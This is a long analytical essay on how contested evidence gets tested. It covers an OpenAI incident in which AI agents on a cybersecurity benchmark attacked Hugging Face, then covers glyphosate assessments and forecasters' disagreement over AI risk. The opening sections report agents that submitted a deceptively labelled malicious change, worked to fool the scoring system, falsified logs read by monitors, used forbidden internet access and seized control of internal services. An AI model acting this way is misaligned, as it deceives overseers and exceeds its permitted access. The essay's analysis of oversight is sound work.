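The model missed a large amount of data when preparing one figure, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking label, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first had been too severe, because the other agents had approved the change.

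Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand and found no case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Adding a second copy of the same model does little to help, because the two copies' errors are correlated. A model from a different developer would probably have made different mistakes, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

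### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The early explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the answers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report similarly describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

The outside investigators disagreed. They concluded that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal it. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of their effort on getting round this check, and searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked.

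To test this, the investigators looked at 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons each agent had given. By its count, 97 agents cited an interest in the scoring system and 89 cited an interest in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring system for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

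Their explanation is still the better one, because it explains why agents that could already produce the answers kept going. But it describes the main motive, and a large minority of agents may have had another. The published report was suitably cautious, stating that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer. METR and Redwood dropped that caution in a statement to Forlini, calling the scorer the main reason.

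OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report, so the difference between the two is more surprising. OpenAI may have been using "cheating" loosely for everything the agents did. Elsewhere, its report does describe attempts to get the scoring system to treat a flag as honestly found.

The remedy depends on the agents' goal. If agents break into other companies' systems to find answers, developers can make break-ins less likely by keeping the answers offline. That would not help if the agents aim to deceive whoever is marking the test. Governments that rely on such tests would then need a way of marking them that the agents cannot study or tamper with.

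### Whether the agents altered the records

The two reports also seem to contradict each other on whether agents succeeded in altering the record of their actions. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had successfully falsified part of the record. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests of the method, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

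Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the transcripts it gave the investigators. But OpenAI did not explain this, and the investigators could not raise it because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. One well-informed question at a hearing might have cleared this up.

OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident relies partly on closer monitoring of what its agents do and write. If agents can change what the monitors read, the plan is weaker than it looks.

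### What no outsider could check

OpenAI is most candid in its report about the warnings it missed, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

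On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. It did not learn until 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which had disclosed the breach four days earlier.

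These admissions are probably true, since a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own carelessness, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they are complete. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies from the outside review, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI told them that switching to a fresh copy of the software service that day had erased the earlier messages, and that they were missing no critical steps. But according to its own report, OpenAI preserved the old service's storage when it took the service offline. The earlier messages may therefore still exist, and an investigator with the power to demand them could find out.

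The agreement also left out how the models had come to behave this way, which OpenAI studied itself. It found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, the model increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. OpenAI nevertheless called the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That description fits its findings poorly, because they suggest that the tendency was already growing before the agents reached ExploitGym. Someone would need to examine the training records to know how widespread the tendency was.

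Outsiders also could not check OpenAI's most reassuring result. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task, and reported that the instructions and software used in its public products can make such compromises more than 100 times rarer. It described some of this work as preliminary experiments. The investigators could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. Locking it away was a sensible precaution, but an outsider would need OpenAI's help to repeat the test.

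The agents' activity after 13 July was also out of scope. OpenAI says that on 19 July agents, some of them running on a different unreleased model, gained extensive control over parts of its research systems. For a government worried about losing control of AI, that episode is at least as important as the attack on Hugging Face, but the only account of it is OpenAI's.

Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and his colleagues report that OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. But the exact wording can strongly affect how a model behaves, and other researchers cannot study that effect without seeing the instructions.

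METR had described a fuller kind of inquiry shortly before. Such an inquiry would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. METR also saw a use for narrower first investigations that could establish basic facts quickly, and the August report was a good example. The UN panel's September brief relied partly on the same accounts, so it did not supply what they left out.

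### What companies and their critics send to regulators

Most government decisions about AI do not follow a dramatic incident. In the United States, an agency that plans a rule normally publishes a draft, invites written comments and must consider them before deciding. Agencies also request comments when they are only gathering information. Anyone can comment, so this is the most open American procedure for disputing evidence about AI.

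Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied what evidence people submit and whether AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, a strategy scholars call information capture. They found 40 requests for comment, from 10 federal agencies, that were closely related to AI and had led to some kind of government response. These requests drew 13,698 comments.

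The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with copies from mass campaigns and files they could not read as text, leaving 2,664 comments. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find every source the comments cited. In a check against 101 comments they had annotated by hand, about four in five of the citations the model identified were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the real ones.

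They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government material and websites. They classified most of them with simple rules. For the harder cases they used another model, Claude Opus 5, kept only answers in which it reported high confidence, and classified the rest by hand. A check of 623 of the model's answers found three errors. The counts are therefore approximate, but the mistakes would distort the comparison between groups only if they were more common for some groups.

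Companies cited fewer sources than other organisations, and individuals cited the fewest. A company's comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many, and those from trade associations about 1.7 times as many. The gap was widest for research, which universities cited about eight times as often as companies did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, so some firms may leave the legal argument to their associations.

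Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through comments alone. That conclusion may be too favorable to the comment process, because a company's main advantage is its knowledge of its own systems, which it can describe without citing a source. The study also left out supplementary documents, so it did not count a technical report that a firm attached but did not cite. The researchers also note that industry can influence policy in other ways, including lobbying and testimony to Congress.

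They also borrow the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between an "issue advocate", who uses evidence to narrow the choice of policies, and an "honest broker", who uses it to widen the choice. They treat civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many sources of every type. But a campaign group can cite many studies that all support its side. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their citations, so the citation counts don't establish which groups presented the evidence fairly.

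More than half of the commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 of them, including civil society groups, companies, universities and trade associations, produced 55% of these citations. Universities had produced 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for companies, which contradicts a statement in the study that businesses refer to their own research most often. Of the companies' citations to their own research, 64% were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. This part of the study was exploratory and covered only 117 citations by companies.

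Preprints made up 42% of research citations, and once the researchers allowed for differences between organisations, no type of commenter relied on them more than another. A regulator who ignored work without peer review would therefore lose a large part of the evidence from every type of commenter. If the regulator accepts such work, someone has to check it, and the comment procedure does not give that job to the commenters' opponents. Opponents may submit a rebuttal if there is time, but they cannot make a company answer a question.

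Agencies also do not have to change much in response to comments. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that the binding text stayed the same in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. No doubt some of those comments did not warrant a change. The analysis also suggests that agencies often cite comments to protect a decision in court.

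### What a legislature could add

A legislative hearing allows follow-up questions in public, but the usual format makes poor use of this. In January 2026, the New York State Senate's internet and technology committee held a hearing on the use of AI in high-risk settings. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026), by the committee's chair, divides the testimony into six panels: labour representatives, industry, organisations that use AI, academics and service providers, advocates, and community representatives.

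The range of witnesses was fair. The makers and users of AI take up about 17 pages of the report, and the labour, advocacy and community panels about 18. But witnesses on separate panels do not speak to each other, and an early panel can answer a later one only if the committee calls it back. Such a hearing collects positions well, but to find out which facts are in dispute, a committee could ask each panel beforehand for a written list of its factual claims, as Mazur did in the power-line dispute, and then seat the witnesses who disagree at the same table.

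The August reports already provide much of this preparation for the Hugging Face breach. A committee could ask OpenAI whether its monitors read the records that the agents had falsified, and whether the messages from before 6 July still exist. It could also ask who decided on 27 June to let the test continue, and what that person knew.

For the first question, the committee needs a questioner who has read both reports and can recognise an evasive answer, probably a technical adviser rather than a legislator with five minutes to speak. For the second, it would need internal documents and testimony from the staff involved, who would need the protection from reprisals that the AEC's witnesses lacked. The third mainly requires the power to demand the files. An oath would help with all three by making false answers riskier, but it does little about questions that nobody thinks to ask.

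There is a good case against compelling companies to give evidence. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them talk to nine of its researchers. Its lawyers would probably have allowed much less conversation under threat of penalties. American air-crash investigators face the same problem, so the law lets them subpoena records but bars their reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar arrangement for AI incidents could preserve some of the openness without letting the company choose the questions.

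It is less clear who would argue the other side. METR wants to keep good relations with developers. Hugging Face was the natural opponent because it had suffered the attack and had its own records, but OpenAI presented the two companies as partners in responding to it. An independent critic would need both money and access to the evidence, and by August 2026 nobody had offered both.

Finally, neither the investigation nor the state senate's hearing ended with a ruling, so nobody could do as Shin's arbitrator does and count a party's silence against it. OpenAI could resume work without convincing anyone that its training was sound, so it lost little by leaving the training records out of the review.

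## Glyphosate: official assessors who reached different answers

OpenAI could decide which records its outside investigators saw. Pesticide makers have less choice, because regulators will not approve a weedkiller until its maker submits full reports of the required safety tests. But many of those reports never become public, so other scientists cannot check how regulators interpreted them. This has mattered a great deal for glyphosate, the world's most widely used herbicide and for decades the active ingredient in Roundup.

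In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had held much the same view since 1991. All three had used some of the same experiments.

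### What each assessor could read

IARC relied on 17 experts from 11 countries, who met for eight days. They found "limited" evidence of cancer in humans, "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals and "strong" evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA (IARC, 2015). IARC calls human evidence "limited" when a causal link is credible but chance, bias or some other cause could still explain the association. An IARC toxicologist says in Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer* that limited human evidence together with sufficient animal evidence puts a substance in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic".

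The EU started from a dossier supporting renewal of glyphosate's approval. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment drafted an assessment, national governments and the applicants commented on it, and EFSA then discussed it with experts from the member states. EFSA (2015) reports that all but one of those experts agreed that neither the human nor the animal studies showed that glyphosate causes cancer.

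IARC's experts could use only published research and public government documents. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017), written by staff of EFSA and the German institute, explains the EU's side of the dispute. It points out that company studies were still the main evidence on animal tumours for both IARC and the EU. IARC knew the older studies from summaries that EPA and a United Nations expert group had published, while the EU's assessors had the original reports.

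The EU also had the full reports of seven newer company studies. IARC's experts had seen the tumour counts from these studies in the online supplement to a review article, but IARC left them out of its evaluation because the supplement lacked details such as how many animals survived and how pathologists had examined them. The EU accepted five of the seven, rejecting one because it was flawed and another because the mice probably had a viral infection. Under its rule, IARC also excluded 66 unpublished studies of DNA damage.

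IARC's rule excluded evidence of possible harm as well as reassuring studies, so missing the reassuring ones doesn't fully explain its alarm. The four rat studies it left out showed no significant increase in tumours. But in one of the three mouse studies it left out, the number of males with malignant lymphoma rose with the dose, from none of 51 to one, two and then five.

The two bodies also assessed different things. IARC assesses an active substance together with the products that contain it. EFSA's *Glyphosate* explains that the agency assessed glyphosate alone and left member states to reassess the products sold in their territories. The products farmers spray are mixtures, and some of the other ingredients may be more toxic to animals than glyphosate. Manufacturers do not disclose the full recipes, so outside researchers often cannot tell which ingredient caused an effect.

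This explains part of the disagreement about DNA damage. In one experiment that IARC reviewed, a commercial mixture altered the DNA in the livers and kidneys of mice, but glyphosate alone did not. That result matters to people who spray the mixture, but it is poor evidence against glyphosate itself. However, IARC also rated the evidence of DNA damage from pure glyphosate as strong, and the tumours behind its "sufficient" rating came from animals that had eaten pure glyphosate. The other ingredients therefore can't explain why the two bodies disagreed about those animals.

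### One mouse study, two methods

Both bodies used a company study from 1983. Researchers fed groups of 50 male mice different amounts of glyphosate for two years, and pathologists then looked for a rare kind of kidney tumour. In 1986 a second group of pathologists, convened at EPA's request, found one more tumour, in a mouse that had eaten no glyphosate.

| Glyphosate in feed (parts per million) | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
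|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice with kidney tumours, first count | 0 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Mice with kidney tumours, recount | 1 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

IARC used a trend test, a test of whether tumours become more common across the four groups as the dose rises. If glyphosate had no effect, a trend as strong as the one in the recount would arise by chance 3.4% of the time. IARC also noted that a historical database of 725 male mice of the same strain contained one kidney tumour. At that rate, about one in 20,000 groups of 50 mice would have three or more tumours. IARC concluded that glyphosate could have caused the increase.

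EFSA's experts gave more weight to pairwise tests, which compare each treated group with the untreated one. In the recount, the highest-dose group had three tumours and the untreated group had one. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 32% of the time. The experts also discounted tumours that appeared only at extreme doses, or at rates previously seen in untreated laboratory animals. The highest dose was 4,841 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. For a 60-kilogram person, that would mean eating about 290 grams of glyphosate daily.

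Each method has a weakness. When no untreated mouse has a tumour, a pairwise test on groups of 50 reaches the usual 5% significance threshold only if at least five treated mice have one. It will therefore miss many real increases in rare tumours, which a trend test is better at detecting. But pathologists examine many organs in both sexes, so there are many chances for a false alarm. Twenty independent tests of a harmless chemical, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one 64% of the time.

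IARC's 3.4% also depends on the choice of test. It matches a one-sided test, which counts only increases in tumours. The 1.6% that EPA had reported for the first count matches a two-sided test, which also allows for decreases and doubles the figure. A two-sided test of the recount gives 6.8%, so by that convention the one extra tumour in an untreated mouse is enough to make the result no longer significant.

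The sensible next step is to check whether the same tumours increase in other studies. IARC trusted the trend test but could not use the newer mouse studies, while EFSA could use those studies but gave little weight to trends.

### The exchange with Portier's group

Christopher Portier, an American biostatistician, had attended IARC's meeting as an invited specialist. In late 2015 he and a large group of scientists wrote to EFSA and others to object to EFSA's assessment. EFSA replied, and in 2016 most of the group answered with a longer critique.

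They argued that kidney tumours had also increased with dose in two of the newer mouse studies, making three in all. EFSA had accepted one of the two but rejected the other because of the suspected infection. The group also cited guidelines, including the EU's own, that recommend trend tests and give priority to comparisons with untreated animals from the same experiment. Much of the historical data in the German report came from a different period, and some of it from a different type of mouse. The FDA commissioner had made a similar point about rats when he overruled the aspartame board.

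The group also complained about secrecy. The German report listed no authors, most of its references were blacked out, and outsiders could not read the confidential studies it relied on. The group was right to object, because nobody can test a claim that unpublished evidence is reassuring without seeing that evidence.

Tarazona and colleagues attribute the different conclusions mainly to the additional studies that the EU considered. That can be only part of the explanation, because some of the disputed trends appeared in the additional mouse studies. The EU's assessors also interpreted the evidence differently.

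Portier's group was hardly neutral. Nine of its members had sat on IARC's working group, and Portier and two others disclosed that they were advising a law firm involved in glyphosate lawsuits. IARC's critics had interests too. *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (2016) presented the work of four expert panels that re-examined the evidence in light of IARC's finding. The panel on animal studies concluded that glyphosate does not cause cancer in laboratory animals. Intertek, a consultancy working for Monsanto, had convened the panels, which the paper's full title calls independent.

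The news agency Reuters raised a more troubling criticism. According to Genetic Literacy Project, a website that defends agricultural technology, Reuters found ten changes between a draft of IARC's chapter on animal studies and the published version. Each change removed a conclusion that glyphosate did not cause tumors, or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. Reuters could not find out who had made the changes. Experts are supposed to revise drafts and may have had good reasons for these revisions, but ten changes in the same direction need an explanation. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, and a similar record would have helped IARC.

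### Farmers and lymphoma

Both bodies considered the same human studies, most of them about non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the blood and lymph system. Some were case-control studies, in which researchers ask people with and without the disease about their past use of pesticides. Several of these found an association between glyphosate and the disease, though people who are ill may remember their exposure differently from people who are well.

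The Agricultural Health Study, a US cohort study, avoided that problem. Its researchers first recorded pesticide use among more than 50,000 farmers and other applicators, then followed them to see who developed cancer. Lymphoma was 1.1 times as common among glyphosate users, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.9.

EFSA's experts thought this study should count for more than the case-control studies. IARC called it large and well conducted but objected that the researchers had not followed people for long enough. The median follow-up was then 6.7 years, and 92 people had developed lymphoma. The interval from 0.7 to 1.9 is compatible with both no effect and nearly twice the risk. IARC combined all the available studies and found a statistically significant association.

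The EU's classification rules use IARC's definition of limited evidence, yet most of EFSA's experts called the human evidence "very limited" and not enough to justify a classification. IARC had treated the animal and DNA evidence as support for the human evidence. EFSA's experts rejected that support, so the disagreement about the mouse studies also affected what each body concluded about farmers.

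Later research has not settled the question. In *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?*, the science journalist Balter writes that one team's large study of agricultural workers found no link to lymphoma. Another team reanalysed that study's data together with several other studies and reported "a compelling link". Balter interviewed both teams at length and still considers the evidence ambiguous.

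### Hazard and risk

People often explain the whole dispute by saying that IARC assesses hazard while regulators assess risk. A hazard can cause harm under some conditions, and the risk it poses also depends on how much of it people encounter. IARC's label describes how strong the evidence is that glyphosate can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes.

In one study of farm families that IARC reviewed, the highest estimated dose in a farmer's body was 0.004 milligrams per kilogram. The mice on the top dose would have absorbed more than 300,000 times as much, even if they absorbed only 30% of what they ate, as rats did in one experiment. A regulator could therefore accept that glyphosate caused the mice's tumours and still let farmers spray it. She would be less comfortable doing so if glyphosate damaged DNA directly, because regulators often assume that no dose of such a chemical is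 completely safe.

But the distinction between hazard and risk does not explain why IARC and EFSA disagreed, because EFSA's main conclusion was also about hazard. *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance glyphosate* (2015) states that glyphosate is unlikely to pose a carcinogenic "hazard" to humans, and that the evidence does not justify classifying it as a carcinogen. A minister whose advisers attributed the dispute to that distinction would have wrongly thought the two bodies agreed about the science.

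The explanation fits the United Nations expert group better. In 2016 the group could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but it thought the amounts in food were unlikely to give anyone cancer. Its position lay between those of IARC and EFSA.

IARC and the EU often classify pesticides differently. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both had assessed and found equivalent classifications for 29. The EU was stricter on 14 and IARC on 11, though these figures add up to 54. The EU's system evidently does not always produce the answer manufacturers want. IARC had assessed eight of its 11 stricter cases recently, so newer evidence may explain some of the differences.

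### The EPA's assessment, in court and under review

In 1985 EPA classified glyphosate as a "possible human carcinogen", according to National Law Review's *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026). Its scientific advisers found the data equivocal, and EPA dropped that classification after another animal study. When IARC disagreed with it in 2015, EPA replied that it had used "a significantly more extensive and relevant dataset", KBIA's *Supreme Court overturns $1.25 million Roundup lawsuit* (2026) reports.

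In June 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the human-health part of EPA's assessment and ordered a new analysis, according to Interia's *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi*. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, says this was partly because EPA had not followed its own guidelines on assessing cancer. The ruling was about how EPA had reached its conclusion and did not establish that glyphosate causes cancer.

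In December 2025, a journal retracted a 25-year-old review that had found glyphosate safe. Gorge News Center's *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review* (2026) reports that Monsanto had ghostwritten it. The review may have misled assessors who relied on it, but the retraction does not change the tumour counts, which come from the individual studies. Whether those counts can be trusted depends on the original records, as it did with Searle's studies of aspartame.

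By then the argument had moved largely to the courts. IARC's finding helped prompt lawsuits by more than 100,000 people, according to *Supreme Court tosses $1.25 million verdict* (Fritze and Owermohle, 2026). On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that people cannot use state law to sue Monsanto for failing to warn them about cancer, because EPA does not require a warning. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that the majority had misunderstood the federal law and left an injured man without a remedy (KCUR, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup*, 2026). The ruling made EPA's opinion legally decisive for the label, four years after another court had rejected EPA's reasoning, but it did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

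In November a judge approved a $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, according to Hindustan Times' *Bayer Clears Major Roundup Hurdle, but a New Study Raises Cancer Link*. EPA had promised its new assessment for the end of 2026 but now expected to finish it in early 2027.

In late 2025 the US health department separately asked the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), a federal research body, to examine glyphosate and cancer. In November 2026 NIEHS scientists released three papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. They found a positive association between glyphosate and blood and lymphatic cancers in people, and signs of cancer in an evaluation of six mouse and nine rat studies. They wrote that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were generally small and "not uniformly replicated across studies", according to Truthout's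 *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*.

These scientists had more animal studies than IARC had used in 2015, and they were still concerned. This suggests that the disagreement would have continued even if IARC could have read everything. But they did not issue a verdict like IARC's. NIEHS's *Protocol Development* explains that the team had planned to rate the strength of the evidence but dropped that step.

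Both American reviews are open to suspicion of political influence, so people who distrust either one will find a reason to dismiss it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who requested the NIEHS review, belonged to a legal team that won a case against Monsanto in 2018. EPA answers to a president who signed an order in February 2026 to increase domestic production of glyphosate, though EPA's administrator has said that he does not want to bias his scientists.

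### What the rivalry was worth

The disagreement improved the official assessments in some ways. IARC's conclusion led both the EU and the United Nations group to reconsider the evidence on cancer. Portier's group then exposed questionable choices in the EU's statistics that might otherwise have gone unnoticed in a technical report few people read. EPA's next assessment is to cover commercial mixtures as well as pure glyphosate, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026).

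The public mostly heard the parts of the assessments that suited one side or the other. Reason's *Supreme Court Quashes Scientifically Bogus Lawsuits Against Roundup Herbicide* (2026) lists four regulators that found glyphosate safe "when used as directed". That is a judgement about risk, so it doesn't refute a finding about hazard. The four findings also aren't independent confirmations, since regulators rely heavily on the same company studies. On the other side, a Center for Biological Diversity press release described the new animal evidence as strong but left out the scientists' warning that the effects were generally small and not always repeated.

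Balter reports that Bayer had settled other claims for up to $11 billion before the November settlement. Its Roundup products for home gardeners no longer contain glyphosate, although EPA never banned it. If IARC is right, this litigation protected people whom the regulators had failed, but if the regulators are right, the lawsuits cost billions and drove a useful product out of garden shops for no good reason. IARC does not deserve all the blame, since it has no regulatory power and did not decide how juries would interpret its classification.

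Governments could avoid much of the confusion by having the assessors reconcile their findings before publishing. The assessors could work from the same full reports and agree on which studies were sound, which tests to use and whether they were judging the pure chemical or the mixtures. They could also agree on terms, because "possible", "probable" and "not likely" come from different systems and are not all answers to the same question, even though they sound like points on one scale.

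But a joint assessment might well have hidden the problem. EFSA's panel looked nearly unanimous, with one expert dissenting, while IARC's separate group reached the opposite conclusion. If IARC had needed EFSA's agreement, the two might have settled on a vague phrase about inconclusive evidence, and fewer people would have asked why the regulators discounted the trends. The case for separate assessors is strongest where one of them depends on evidence from the industry it regulates, as AI assessors often do. Merging the bodies would also make it easier for a government or a company to influence the only official answer.

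It would probably be better to let the assessors publish separate conclusions but require them to explain jointly where they differ. For the 1983 mouse study, a single page could give both counts, the results of both kinds of test, and each body's reasons for trusting or discounting them. The joint account should also state what each body would conclude if it accepted the other's choice of studies. The working group that EPA and the health department set up in September could do this for the two American reviews. The group plans to publish some of its material, but EPA is free to decide how much weight to give the health department's evidence.

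## Forecasters who disagree about AI catastrophe

IARC and EFSA published separate assessments of glyphosate, and neither had to say what evidence would change its conclusion. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American nonprofit, asked two groups who disagreed about the danger of AI, 22 people in all, to say what evidence would change their minds. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting together. At the end, the groups' estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently wreck civilisation by 2100 still differed by a factor of more than 100.

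### The 2022 tournament

The disagreement had emerged in an earlier FRI project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on AI or other possible threats to humanity and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future.

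Participants first forecast alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so FRI also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Months of discussion barely changed either group's view. Some readers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them.

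### Eight weeks of argument

FRI designed its 2023 project partly to test that explanation. It was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project worked.

FRI recruited eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, it recruited eleven people whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. FRI defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1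 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The sceptics received a reading list on the dangers of AI and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. This should have been enough to show whether careful forecasters only needed more exposure to the case for worrying. The project was a weaker test of whether the concerned group would have changed its views after equally long exposure to the sceptics' case. Pairs from opposite groups also held about 35 moderated calls, each an hour long, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

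| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave outside events as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously than these participants had expected.

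Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap either. In a closing survey, each side's summary of the other's best arguments fairly closely matched what the other side had written. But Rosenberg and colleagues made that comparison themselves, and some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them.

### What a crux is worth

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change someone's view of the main question. FRI wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. The participants and organisers thought of about 250, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely the event in each question was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

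A crux is worth little if a forecaster already knows the answer, or if neither answer would move her much. FRI's measure, the value of information, takes account of both. Let p be her present estimate of the chance of catastrophe and c the chance that the answer to the crux is yes. Her estimate would become q₁ after a yes and q₀ after a no. Then:

value = c × D(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, p)

where D measures how far the new estimate is from the old one:

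D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

D comes from a system that scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If q is right, D is how much her score would improve on average if she switched from p to q.

Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks there is a 25% chance that tests will find some dangerous ability by 2030. A yes would raise her estimate to 50% and a no would lower it to 10%. With natural logarithms, D is 0.223 for a yes and 0.037 for a no, so the crux is worth 0.25 × 0.223 + 0.75 × 0.037, or about 0.083. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.500, so the crux offers about 17% of the most she could learn. If she thought a yes had only a 1% chance, but would still raise her estimate to 50%, the crux would offer less than 0.5%.

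FRI's cruxes mostly scored far below 17%. The best crux for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who work on making AI do what its developers intend) would halve their estimates of the danger. It scored 2.4% of the maximum for the group's median member. The best crux for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and it scored 1.2%. When Rosenberg and colleagues instead used the best question for each person, the median scores were about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

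Each group would therefore learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds. This is partly reasonable, since a change of mind among people whose reasoning you trust suggests that they have seen something new. But the median sceptic would not have changed their forecast at all if the alignment researchers had become less worried. A government that relies on eminent specialists to reassure or alarm the public should expect a similar response from anyone who doesn't already trust those specialists.

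### The question that would narrow the gap most

FRI also calculated how much the answer to each question would narrow the disagreement between members of opposite groups. The question that would narrow it most was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

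Rosenberg and colleagues work through the calculation for the middle pair of the 121 possible pairs, a sceptic and a concerned forecaster given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%. If they didn't, Blake's would hardly change and Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance, which FRI's method combines into 22%.

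The two forecasts are now 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would widen to about 30 points if the question resolved yes and narrow to about 19 if it resolved no. With a 22% chance of a yes, the expected gap is 0.22 × 30 + 0.78 × 19, or between 21 and 22 points. On FRI's logarithmic scale, answering the question would remove an expected 5.35% of the disagreement.

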